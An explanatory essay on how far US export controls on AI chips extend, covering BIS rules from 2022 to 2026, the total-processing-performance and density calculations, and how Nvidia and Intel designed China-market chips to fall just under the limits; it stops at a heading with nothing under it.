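# How far export controls on AI chips should extend

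## What an export control list covers and how it can grow

An export control is a government rule that requires sellers to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep the most capable ones out of China, and it has changed the rules every year since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

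An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. AI chips are used for two tasks, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The chips constantly pass results to one another, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One request needs far fewer chips than training does, though a popular service still needs a great many in total. Inference also depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. A chip can be weak at one task and good at the other. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026)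 gives the example of the H20, a version of Nvidia's H100 with fewer cores, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and optimised for inference.

### What a listing does

An export control list is the official list of items that sellers need a licence to send to certain destinations or users. In October 2022 BIS added entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. The entries also apply to some goods shipped from outside the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS claims authority over many foreign-made chips on the grounds that their makers use American technology, software or equipment.

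Listing an item requires the seller to apply for a licence to export it, rather than banning the export outright. The outcome then depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale with no presumption either way. BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to ship, on stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence.

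The same chip can be subject to any of these treatments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked through examples under the October 2023 rules. BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an H100 to China, but would probably grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. It would judge a sale to the German subsidiary of Tencent, a Chinese company, case by case. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, qualified for an exception. A seller had to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping one to China, and needed no licence to ship one to Vietnam.

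A government can loosen or tighten an export control by changing how it reviews license applications, without changing the list. In January 2026, BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. By May, BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

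### What the controls are for

How long the list should be depends on what it is meant to prevent, and officials have given more than one answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "military modernization", including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. It described Chinese use of such computing in military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, missile design and the tracking of citizens. A year later, in a passage that CSET quotes, BIS shifted its emphasis to chips that can "train frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of the day, with the greatest potential for advanced warfare.

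If the only purpose is to stop the largest training runs, the list can be short. It needs to cover the best data-centre chips and whatever can replace them in bulk. The controls can tolerate some leakage, because a few hundred chips are not enough to train a frontier model.

Military use is harder to restrict. A laboratory that simulates warheads or a unit that processes radar signals may need only a modest number of chips, and not necessarily the newest, so what matters is who has them. If officials could tell military buyers from civilian ones, a list of names would mostly be enough. Before 2022 the United States relied on such a list, the Entity List, on which BIS puts foreign firms and institutions that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS argued in the 2022 rule that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins commercial and defence development, had made it harder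 to tell which items were for forbidden uses. If one accepts that argument, controls on a whole country follow fairly naturally. The argument also sets no obvious limit on how far controls should extend, since nearly any civilian buyer might pass something on.

The widest purpose is to slow Chinese AI in general. Inference chips, memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing would then all belong on the list, and only cost would limit it. Officials have seldom stated this aim so directly, but Geoffrey Gertz, in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), quotes President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, on the need to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technology, a much broader aim than keeping chips out of weapons programmes. BIS left the scope of the controls open from the start, inviting comments in its 2022 rule on whether "a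 broader or different scope of control" was warranted.

### Six directions of growth

The scope of an export control includes more than its list of chips. BIS can add other items, as it did in December 2024 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists that first among eight major changes made at the time. BIS can also add destinations. The first chip controls applied to China and Macau, and in October 2023 the agency extended them to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. A control can also depend on who owns the buyer. Since October 2023, a chip sale almost anywhere has needed a licence if the seller knows that the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China or another country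 under an American arms embargo. CSET notes that BIS had never before used a headquarters test to deal with circumvention.

A fourth way to extend controls is by end use. The 2022 rule required a licence for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, so the need for a licence could depend on a shipment's purpose as well as its contents. Controls can also extend back along the supply chain to the machines that make chips, which BIS restricted in the same rule. A government can also attach requirements to the chip itself. For example, before an H200 goes to China, it must travel from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests its capabilities.

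Expanding controls in one of these directions increases the effect of expanding them in the others. When BIS listed a chip in 2022, exporters had to consider whether they needed a license to sell it to China. For a chip listed after October 2023, they have to consider this for sales to more than forty countries, and to Chinese-owned firms in most other countries.

### Telling scope creep from an update

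Scope creep is growth beyond what a control's stated purpose requires. Growth alone doesn't show scope creep, because chips improve and sellers redesign them, and a list that never changed would soon control obsolete chips. A workable test is to ask what would go wrong without a single provision, rather than a whole rule, since a rule usually mixes several kinds of provision.

An addition to a control list serves the original aim if, without it, the activity the control was meant to stop would go ahead. In October 2022 BIS defined the controlled chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and BIS concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS updated the control in 2023 by rewriting its criteria to cover them.

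Some additions to a control list are evasion-prevention controls, meant to stop people getting round a rule already in force. Examples are the headquarters test and the November 2026 control on remote access, which covers large data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the remote access control was meant to ensure that nobody could circumvent "existing restrictions" through data centres in third countries.

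Controls meant to prevent evasion deserve the most suspicion, though they are often justified. The reason for each one comes from the rule before it, so a government can greatly expand its first short list without ever deciding to adopt a broader aim. It also helps to ask how much escapes by the route in question and whether the earlier rule still stands. BIS now weighs H200 sales to China case by case, so a control on renting H200s to Chinese firms abroad protects a restriction that BIS has relaxed. The same control has a firmer basis for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which BIS has kept from direct sale to China.

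If an addition could be dropped without harming the original purpose or an earlier rule, it serves a new aim. Reuters reported on a February 2026 draft rule under which BIS, when licensing exports of 200,000 chips or more, would have considered whether the buyer's country had invested in American data centres or given security guarantees. BIS reportedly withdrew the draft in March. The guarantees may well protect the earlier rules, but the investment has nothing to do with Chinese military modernisation. A new aim may be legitimate, but its supporters have to argue for it openly and cannot rely on the case made in 2022.

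The test excludes little when the stated purpose is vague. If the aim is "military modernization" and the premise is military-civil fusion, almost any addition passes. Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that a policy first presented as protecting a narrow set of critical technologies has gradually widened to cover large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. Whether this widening counts as creep depends on which of the stated purposes one holds the government to.

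### Two ways for a list to be wrong

An export control list can omit important chips or include unimportant ones. One omission was the H800, which Nvidia sold legally and the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model. The RTX 4090 is closer to the opposite mistake, since it is a video game card that the 2023 rules covered because it is fast.

When a rule uses a single measure of performance, a lower limit misses fewer of the chips the government wants to control but catches more of those it doesn't. According to CSET's account of the 2023 revision, officials probably wanted to cut the limit on total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's speed, from 4,800 to 1,600, so that buyers could not get around it by using more of the weaker chips. That change alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards, which the government did not want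 to control. BIS therefore added two more criteria, performance density (roughly, speed for a given area of chip) and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Better criteria can reduce both errors at once, but they make the rule more complicated, and the 2023 rule still covered some gaming cards.

Putting every doubtful item on a control list can backfire by causing officials to miss dangerous exports. Robert Gates (2010) described this problem in *Export-Control Reform*, a speech he gave as US defence secretary. In 1982 he became the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, a job that included tracking forbidden transfers of American technology, and he found that the list was too long for the agency to monitor. Its staff were spending time on things "you could buy at RadioShack", an electronics chain, which left less time for the critical items. By 2010 officials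 were reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to EU and NATO countries and approving well over 95 per cent of them. Gates was describing a far longer list than the one for AI chips, so his figures do not apply to chips, but staff who check harmless chip sales still have less time for harmful ones.

### "Small yard, high fence"

Gates proposed a system with "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* records a close variant, "higher fences around fewer items", as the common description of the Obama administration's approach. The phrase "small yard, high fence" seems to have come later. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks credit it to Gates in a late 2018 essay that appears in Majalla's *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, and explain it as being selective about which technologies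 to protect and aggressive in protecting them. Gates did propose the idea, but the prepared text of his 2010 speech doesn't mention a yard, so it is doubtful that the phrase is his.

The phrase became official policy on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued the first chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a journal article that compares the policy with Western controls on the Soviet bloc, takes the phrase to mean cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance.

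Gates used the image of a fenced yard to argue for shortening a long list that got in the way of trade with allies, while Sullivan used it to defend new restrictions and promise that they would stay narrow. The image describes export controls poorly, because they can grow in six ways. A control can cover the same number of chips while applying to more countries and owners and imposing more duties. CSET described the revised rules of October 2023 as a "bigger yard" with a "higher fence".

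### US rules on AI chips, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Action | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS lists advanced AI chips (3A090) and computers containing them (4A090) for China, and restricts chipmaking tools | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS changes the performance criteria, adds 43 countries and introduces the headquarters test | CSET |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | CSIS |
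| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 to China | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales to China, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Congressional Research Service |
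| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to firms that listed companies own by 50% or more | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends that ownership rule for a year, and later until 10 January 2027 | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and equivalent chips to case-by-case review for China | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2026 | BIS controls remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) |

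## How a chip's performance decides whether it is controlled

An exporter has to classify an AI chip before it can tell whether a sale needs a licence. Under entry 3A090, as BIS rewrote it in October 2023, the exporter must calculate the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and judge whether the chip is a data-centre product. The resulting categories were still in force in June 2026, when the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described BIS guidance on sales to firms with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries.

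### Calculating TPP

Most of the work in training or running an AI model is one small calculation, repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate. In the 2023 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security based its measure of speed on it:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Datasheets normally include this doubling already, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

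The score includes bit length because the same circuits can often do twice as many 8-bit calculations as 16-bit ones. Without it, a chip would look twice as fast just because its maker quoted its 8-bit speed. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 limit with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the exporter uses the highest score.

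Datasheets often list a higher speed than the one exporters must use to calculate total processing performance (TPP). Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. This feature, called sparsity, doubles the advertised speed but is excluded from TPP. For example, Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion operations a second, but only 661 trillion count.

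The 2022 rule used nearly the same measure but did not define "operations", and companies complained that they could calculate the result in more than one way. BIS worked out the new definition with one of its technical advisory committees.

If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. CSET explains that the total also includes all the packages bonded to one circuit board, because the export regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to cover them together. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,500 is too low for any control, but a board with two of them bonded to it has a TPP of 3,000 and may need a licence.

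A computer falls under 4A090 if any one integrated circuit inside it exceeds the limit, so a server with eight separate cards that are each below the limit is not controlled under that entry. BIS says in the 2023 rule that both entries rest on "the performance of a single chip", which fits CSET's account only if a board of bonded chips counts as one chip.

### Calculating performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a logic die performs calculations rather than storing data. Only dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors count, which according to CSET typically means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding a cheap die made with older technology.

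CSET also reports that a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that the whole area of a logic die counts, including its caches (small stores of data next to the processing units), but separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not. Any parts of the die that the maker has switched off therefore count too. Nvidia makes slower versions of its chips by disabling some of their cores, which lowers TPP and density in the same proportion.

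Performance density is harder for outsiders to check than TPP, because companies don't always publish die sizes. When CSET classified several hundred chips, it could not find the die sizes for some of them.

### The data-centre criterion and the bands

The limits are much stricter for chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, and meeting either condition is enough. According to CSET, BIS and compliance lawyers would consider whether the chip has features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and whether the maker promotes it for data centres in press releases or datasheets. This is the only part of the classification that depends on a company's intentions and sales material as well as on the hardware.

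These are the bands for exports to China and the other listed countries:

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment under 3A090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| Data centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Licence exception |
| Data centre | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence exception |
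| Data centre | Any other combination | Any other combination | No licence |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence exception |
| Other | Below 4,800 | Any | No licence |

The exception in the table is called Notified Advanced Computing because a seller must notify BIS before shipping to China. BIS can object, and the exception does not cover sales to military users. In April 2024 BIS moved shipments that need no notice, such as those to many of the other listed countries, into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized, according to the Federal Register.

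The density limits effectively set minimum die areas. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is uncontrolled only if its density is below 3.2, so it needs at least 750 square millimetres of logic die. At 2,400 and above, the density has to be below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres, but standard chipmaking equipment can't print a die much larger than 850. In practice, then, the TPP limit for an uncontrolled data-centre chip made from a single modern die is 2,400, half the 4,800 that people usually quote.

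### Five chips worked through

The following results come from Nvidia's specifications for four well-known chips and the B300, a recent Blackwell data-centre chip. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The H100 is the version for Nvidia's own server socket.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Density | Result under the 2023 bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
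| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Full licence |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Full licence |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | No licence |
| RTX 4090 | 661 × 8 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Licence exception |
| B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | Two dies, at most about 1,720 together | Above 32 | Full licence |

The A100 exceeds the 4,800 limit by 4 per cent and the density limit of 5.92 by 2 per cent. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could have freed the chip from control by making it 4 per cent slower. Under the 2023 bands, the same cut would only move it into the group that qualifies for the exception. Nvidia would have to cut its speed by more than half to free it from control altogether.

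The H100 is more than three times over both limits. Nvidia would have to remove 85 per cent of its speed to get its TPP below 2,400. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the 2023 limits, is very nearly that chip, with the same die area as the H100 and 15 per cent of its TPP. It is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the 2,400 limit and 9 per cent below the density limit of 3.2. In 16-bit terms, it does 148 trillion operations a second, and 150 trillion would have put it under control. BIS required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025, so staying below the limits has not always kept a chip free of control.

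The RTX 4090 is faster than the A100 by this measure and has a much higher performance density. Its score is 10 per cent above the 4,800 threshold, and it would need a full licence if it were not a gaming card.

The B300's TPP is almost twelve times the limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 23.6 times that of the H20, which agrees with the table. The B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, a very coarse format that is useful mainly for running models. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more typical of training, it would score about 36,000. The chip would need a full licence at either figure, but counting only the highest score can make a chip look better at training than it is.

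### Why BIS added density

The 2022 TPP limit of 4,800 did not cover smaller data-centre chips. Nvidia's L4, for example, has a TPP of about 1,940, so eight of them together have nearly the TPP of one H100. BIS said it added performance density to the rule to stop buyers from getting round the control by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Lowering the TPP limit instead would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming cards.

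A limit on TPP alone could not cover the L4 without also covering the V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2017, because the V100's TPP of 2,000 is slightly higher. Their densities differ much more, at about 2.5 for the V100 and 6.6 for the L4, because the V100 uses 815 square millimetres of silicon and the L4 uses 295. As a result, the L4 requires a full licence and the V100 requires none.

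Besides sparing old products, density serves as a rough proxy for what a chip costs to run. A denser chip usually comes from a newer manufacturing process and uses less electricity for the same work. The L4 draws about a quarter of the V100's power. Someone could in theory match a modern cluster with V100s, but would pay far more for electricity, buildings and cooling.

Nvidia makes its gaming cards on the same modern processes as its data-centre chips, so the manufacturing process doesn't distinguish them. The RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, uses the same die design as the L4 and has nearly the same TPP and density. Only the data-centre criterion separates the two. BIS said it included the criterion to keep the wider bands from catching more and more gaming chips as they improved. A few ordinary computer processors have still crossed the limits, which was not intended.

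### Memory, and why it matters more for running models

Neither TPP nor density measures memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the controls leave out both the size of a chip's memory and its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but higher memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350.

How useful this is depends on the task. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory. If it is serving a single user, it does only one multiply-accumulate with each weight before it has to fetch them all again for the next token.

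A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token for a single user, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its processing units are idle nearly all the time. An H20 has less processing power and needs about half a millisecond for the arithmetic, but it is faster overall because it reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds.

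In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, because the text already exists and the chip doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next. Each weight it fetches is used in thousands of calculations. The arithmetic therefore takes longer than the fetching, and a chip with more than six times the TPP is much faster.

The H20's advantage has limits even in running models. Services usually process many users' requests together, reading the weights from memory once for all of them. On the figures above, the H20 falls behind once it serves about 45 users at a time, because arithmetic becomes its bottleneck. That point comes later for long conversations, because the chip also has to fetch a separate record of each one from memory. Reading a user's prompt resembles training because the whole text is available at once, so TPP matters more there. TPP is therefore a fair guide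 to a chip's value for training but a poor one for inference, and how much this matters depends on which use the government wants to restrict.

The gap between chips' processing speed and their memory bandwidth is growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, speed grows about elevenfold in five years and bandwidth not quite threefold. Memory bandwidth will limit performance on more tasks, and TPP will become a less accurate measure of how well a chip performs them.

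BIS has recognised the problem in other rules. It lists high-bandwidth memory separately, under 3A090.c, if the memory moves more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its package. But that entry does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review under a rule that limits both TPP and memory bandwidth. A chip qualifies for that review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 meets both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The B300, at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, exceeds both. However, the rule changed how BIS reviews applications, not the bands in 3A090.

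### Links, software and real speed

When BIS rewrote the criteria in 2023, it dropped the limit on the speed of links between chips, so slow links like the H800's could no longer exempt a fast chip. The change also meant fast links could not subject a slow chip to controls. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's, so a large group of H20s is more useful for training than their TPP alone would indicate. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to report the speed of these links but does not limit it.

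Chips with the same TPP can perform very differently because of their software. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, its programming system, which they judge to be more efficient and more widely supported by other software than its rivals from AMD and Intel. A buyer who switches to another company's chip may get less work out of the same peak speed, at least until engineers have adapted their programs. Good software can also make up for weak hardware. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and offset their slower links by reorganising how the chips shared the work.

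TPP is also a theoretical peak that chips rarely reach. CSET explains in a later analysis of ordinary processors that the calculation assumes the chip is properly cooled, its data is already inside the processor, memory never slows it down, and no operation has to wait for another. Large training runs often achieve less than half the peak. Because the shortfall differs between chips and tasks, a chip with a higher TPP can do less useful work than one with a lower TPP.

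Finally, TPP measures a single chip, but a buyer can spend a budget on many. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300's 23.6-fold advantage over the H20 shrank to about fivefold when they compared TPP per dollar. BIS has begun to use total TPP as well as the TPP of single chips. Its November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-owned and certain other foreign companies, according to Morrison Foerster. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 214 B300s.

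A measure of useful work would be fairer, but BIS would have to choose which models to test, with what software and on how many chips, and a seller could dispute every choice. An exporter can usually calculate TPP from a brochure before the chip leaves the factory. But makers of ordinary processors seldom publish the peak speed that the formula needs. CSET found that companies calculating it themselves had to choose between the processor's normal clock speed and its faster "boost" speed, and BIS had given no guidance on which to use.

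## Chips designed to fall just under the limits

Anyone can calculate TPP from published figures, so a chip designer can work out a chip's TPP before it exists and aim just below the limit. Nvidia has done this twice for the Chinese market. Both times the US government later decided that the product was too useful and restricted it, along with other chips that had played no part in the dispute.

The table shows the main chips and whether a seller needed a full licence to ship each one to China. Link speed and memory speed (bandwidth) are in gigabytes per second.

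| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | From April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| L40S | 5,864 | No fast links | 864 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
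| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Not yet on sale | No licence | Licence |

### October 2022: slower links

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote two conditions into 3A090, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. Its performance had to be 4,800 or more, on nearly the same measure as today's TPP. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory. The A100 scores 4,992 and can exchange exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS evidently set both limits to cover it.

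A maker could avoid the rule by keeping a chip under either limit. The A100 would have needed only a small cut in processing speed, but the H100 would have needed a cut of 70 per cent. Slowing the links between chips worked for both. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which have links of 400 gigabytes a second and do AI arithmetic as fast as the originals.

Nvidia had disclosed in August 2022 that $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk, according to Fortune (2023), and it moved quickly. Euronews (2022) reported that the A800 went into production in the third quarter, which even on Nvidia's financial calendar ended only three weeks after the rule came out. At least two large Chinese server makers were already advertising the chip, one of them in a product that had previously used the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export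 control" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". BIS had also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600, so Nvidia could not have just slowed the A100's links with software that a customer might undo.

Intel did much the same with its Gaudi 2. The ordinary version has 24 network ports, each carrying 100 gigabits a second in both directions, for a total of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Intel cut the Chinese version to 21 ports, which Tom's Hardware judged in *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market* would limit the performance of servers "somewhat". Intel appears to have kept as many ports as the limit allowed. BIS counted all of a chip's connections except memory, and the Gaudi 2's connection to its host server adds about 64 gigabytes a second. The total is therefore 589 gigabytes a second with 21 ports, and would be 614 with 22.

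### October 2023: no more credit for slow links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link-speed condition a year later, after judging the altered chips nearly as good for training. That alone covered the A800 and H800, because both score above 4,800. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, reported that officials said the new density threshold would capture the two chips, but the published bands covered both without it. The density threshold was a precaution against the next redesign, and BIS said that it added the measure "to prevent technical workarounds".

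Removing the link-speed condition also extended the controls to chips that were not designed to avoid it. Many fast processors have no special links because their buyers don't need them. One is the L40S, a data-centre card that Nvidia sells for graphics and running models. It communicates with other chips only through its host server, so the 2022 rule did not apply to it, even though its TPP is higher than the A100's. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule covered the L40S, the similar L40 and the RTX 4090 gaming card, as well as the A800 and H800.

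BIS justified this wider reach by saying that less powerful chips could still train large AI systems if the buyer had enough money. That makes the L40S a reasonable target. The argument is weaker for a gaming card, and BIS asked for comments on how to exempt chips that would be of no concern for large-scale training.

BIS also tried to make the limit less abrupt through the exception that requires notice before a sale to China. A company whose chip fell just below 4,800 would still have to notify the agency before selling it there.

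Nvidia had little time to adjust. BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November. It had already rejected calls for longer notice, arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. A similar rush happened on a smaller scale in 2023. Fortune (2023), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had finished its deliveries to China for the year and was trying to ship some 2024 orders before the deadline. The new rule reportedly threatened $5 billion of orders. On 23 October, 25 days before the rule was due to take effect, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

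### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast memory

Nvidia had slowed the links between chips in the A800 and H800 while keeping their arithmetic speed. For its next Chinese chip, the H20, it cut arithmetic speed instead and kept fast links and fast memory. BIS's limits no longer covered link speed and had never covered the memory speed of a finished AI chip, so Nvidia could make both as fast as it liked.

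Nvidia also avoided having to notify BIS of sales by keeping the H20 just under 2,400. Because chips between 2,400 and 4,800 required notice, it had become more profitable to design a chip just under 2,400 than just under 4,800.

Intel also planned chips for China that would fall just under the limit. TechNode (2024), a news site that covers Chinese technology, found two China-only models in Intel's white paper for the Gaudi 3. It reported that they were due in June and September 2024 and might need a performance cut of around 92 per cent. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the Chinese version would do 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same as Nvidia's H20. Intel and Nvidia started from quite different chips and reached the same total processing performance (TPP), which suggests that the limit determined the figure and engineering had little influence on it.

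Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue, for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, even though the government had restricted the chip on 9 April.

By then, allowing H20 sales was also inconsistent with the December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory, which BIS had introduced to hold back Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's. Chinese companies that could not import the memory by itself could still import the same kind attached to an H20. CSIS points out that anyone who buys a modern AI chip also buys the memory inside it, and cites an estimate that memory accounts for about half of an Nvidia AI chip's manufacturing cost.

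### April 2025: a licence requirement by letter

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China and to companies headquartered there, rather than rewriting 3A090 to cover the chip. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

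The limits became known through Nvidia's competitor Intel, which told its Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it reached any one of three bandwidth limits. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) lists them: 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory, 1,100 for other connections, or 1,700 for the two combined. investingLive, summarising the same reports, said that Nvidia's H20 and Intel's Gaudi chips "far exceed" these limits, but the H20 exceeds only two of them. Its memory bandwidth and combined bandwidth are each almost three times the limit, while its other connections run at 900 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 1,100.

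The combined limit is the hardest to design around. If Nvidia kept the H20's links at 900 gigabytes a second, its memory speed could be no more than 800, a fifth of what it is now. If Nvidia slowed the links to allow faster memory, a separate limit would still cap memory speed at 1,400. Makers had got round the two earlier rules by giving up whatever BIS measured and keeping or improving the rest, which the combined limit makes much harder.

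The government's stated reason was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. BIS had controlled supercomputers since 2022, defining them as systems that can do 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or half that number of 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). An H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would qualify. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that it used to train a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule.

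That rule depends on what the seller knows about the end use. A company that sells chips to a Chinese cloud provider in several batches may never learn that they all ended up in one hall. Once the chip itself needs a licence, the government no longer has to show what the seller knew. According to the official account, then, the April requirement was meant to prevent evasion. It covered every H20 sale in China to stop an unknown number of large installations.

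It also applied to chips other than the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that it covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, and Intel had to tell customers that its Gaudi chips now needed licences, although the public argument had been almost entirely about Nvidia. The memory limit was also low enough to affect the most expensive gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1,800 gigabytes a second. In August 2025, when the limit was four months old and had never appeared in the published rules, Nvidia released a Chinese version designed to stay under it, at 1,344 gigabytes a second.

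### Summer 2025: the reversal

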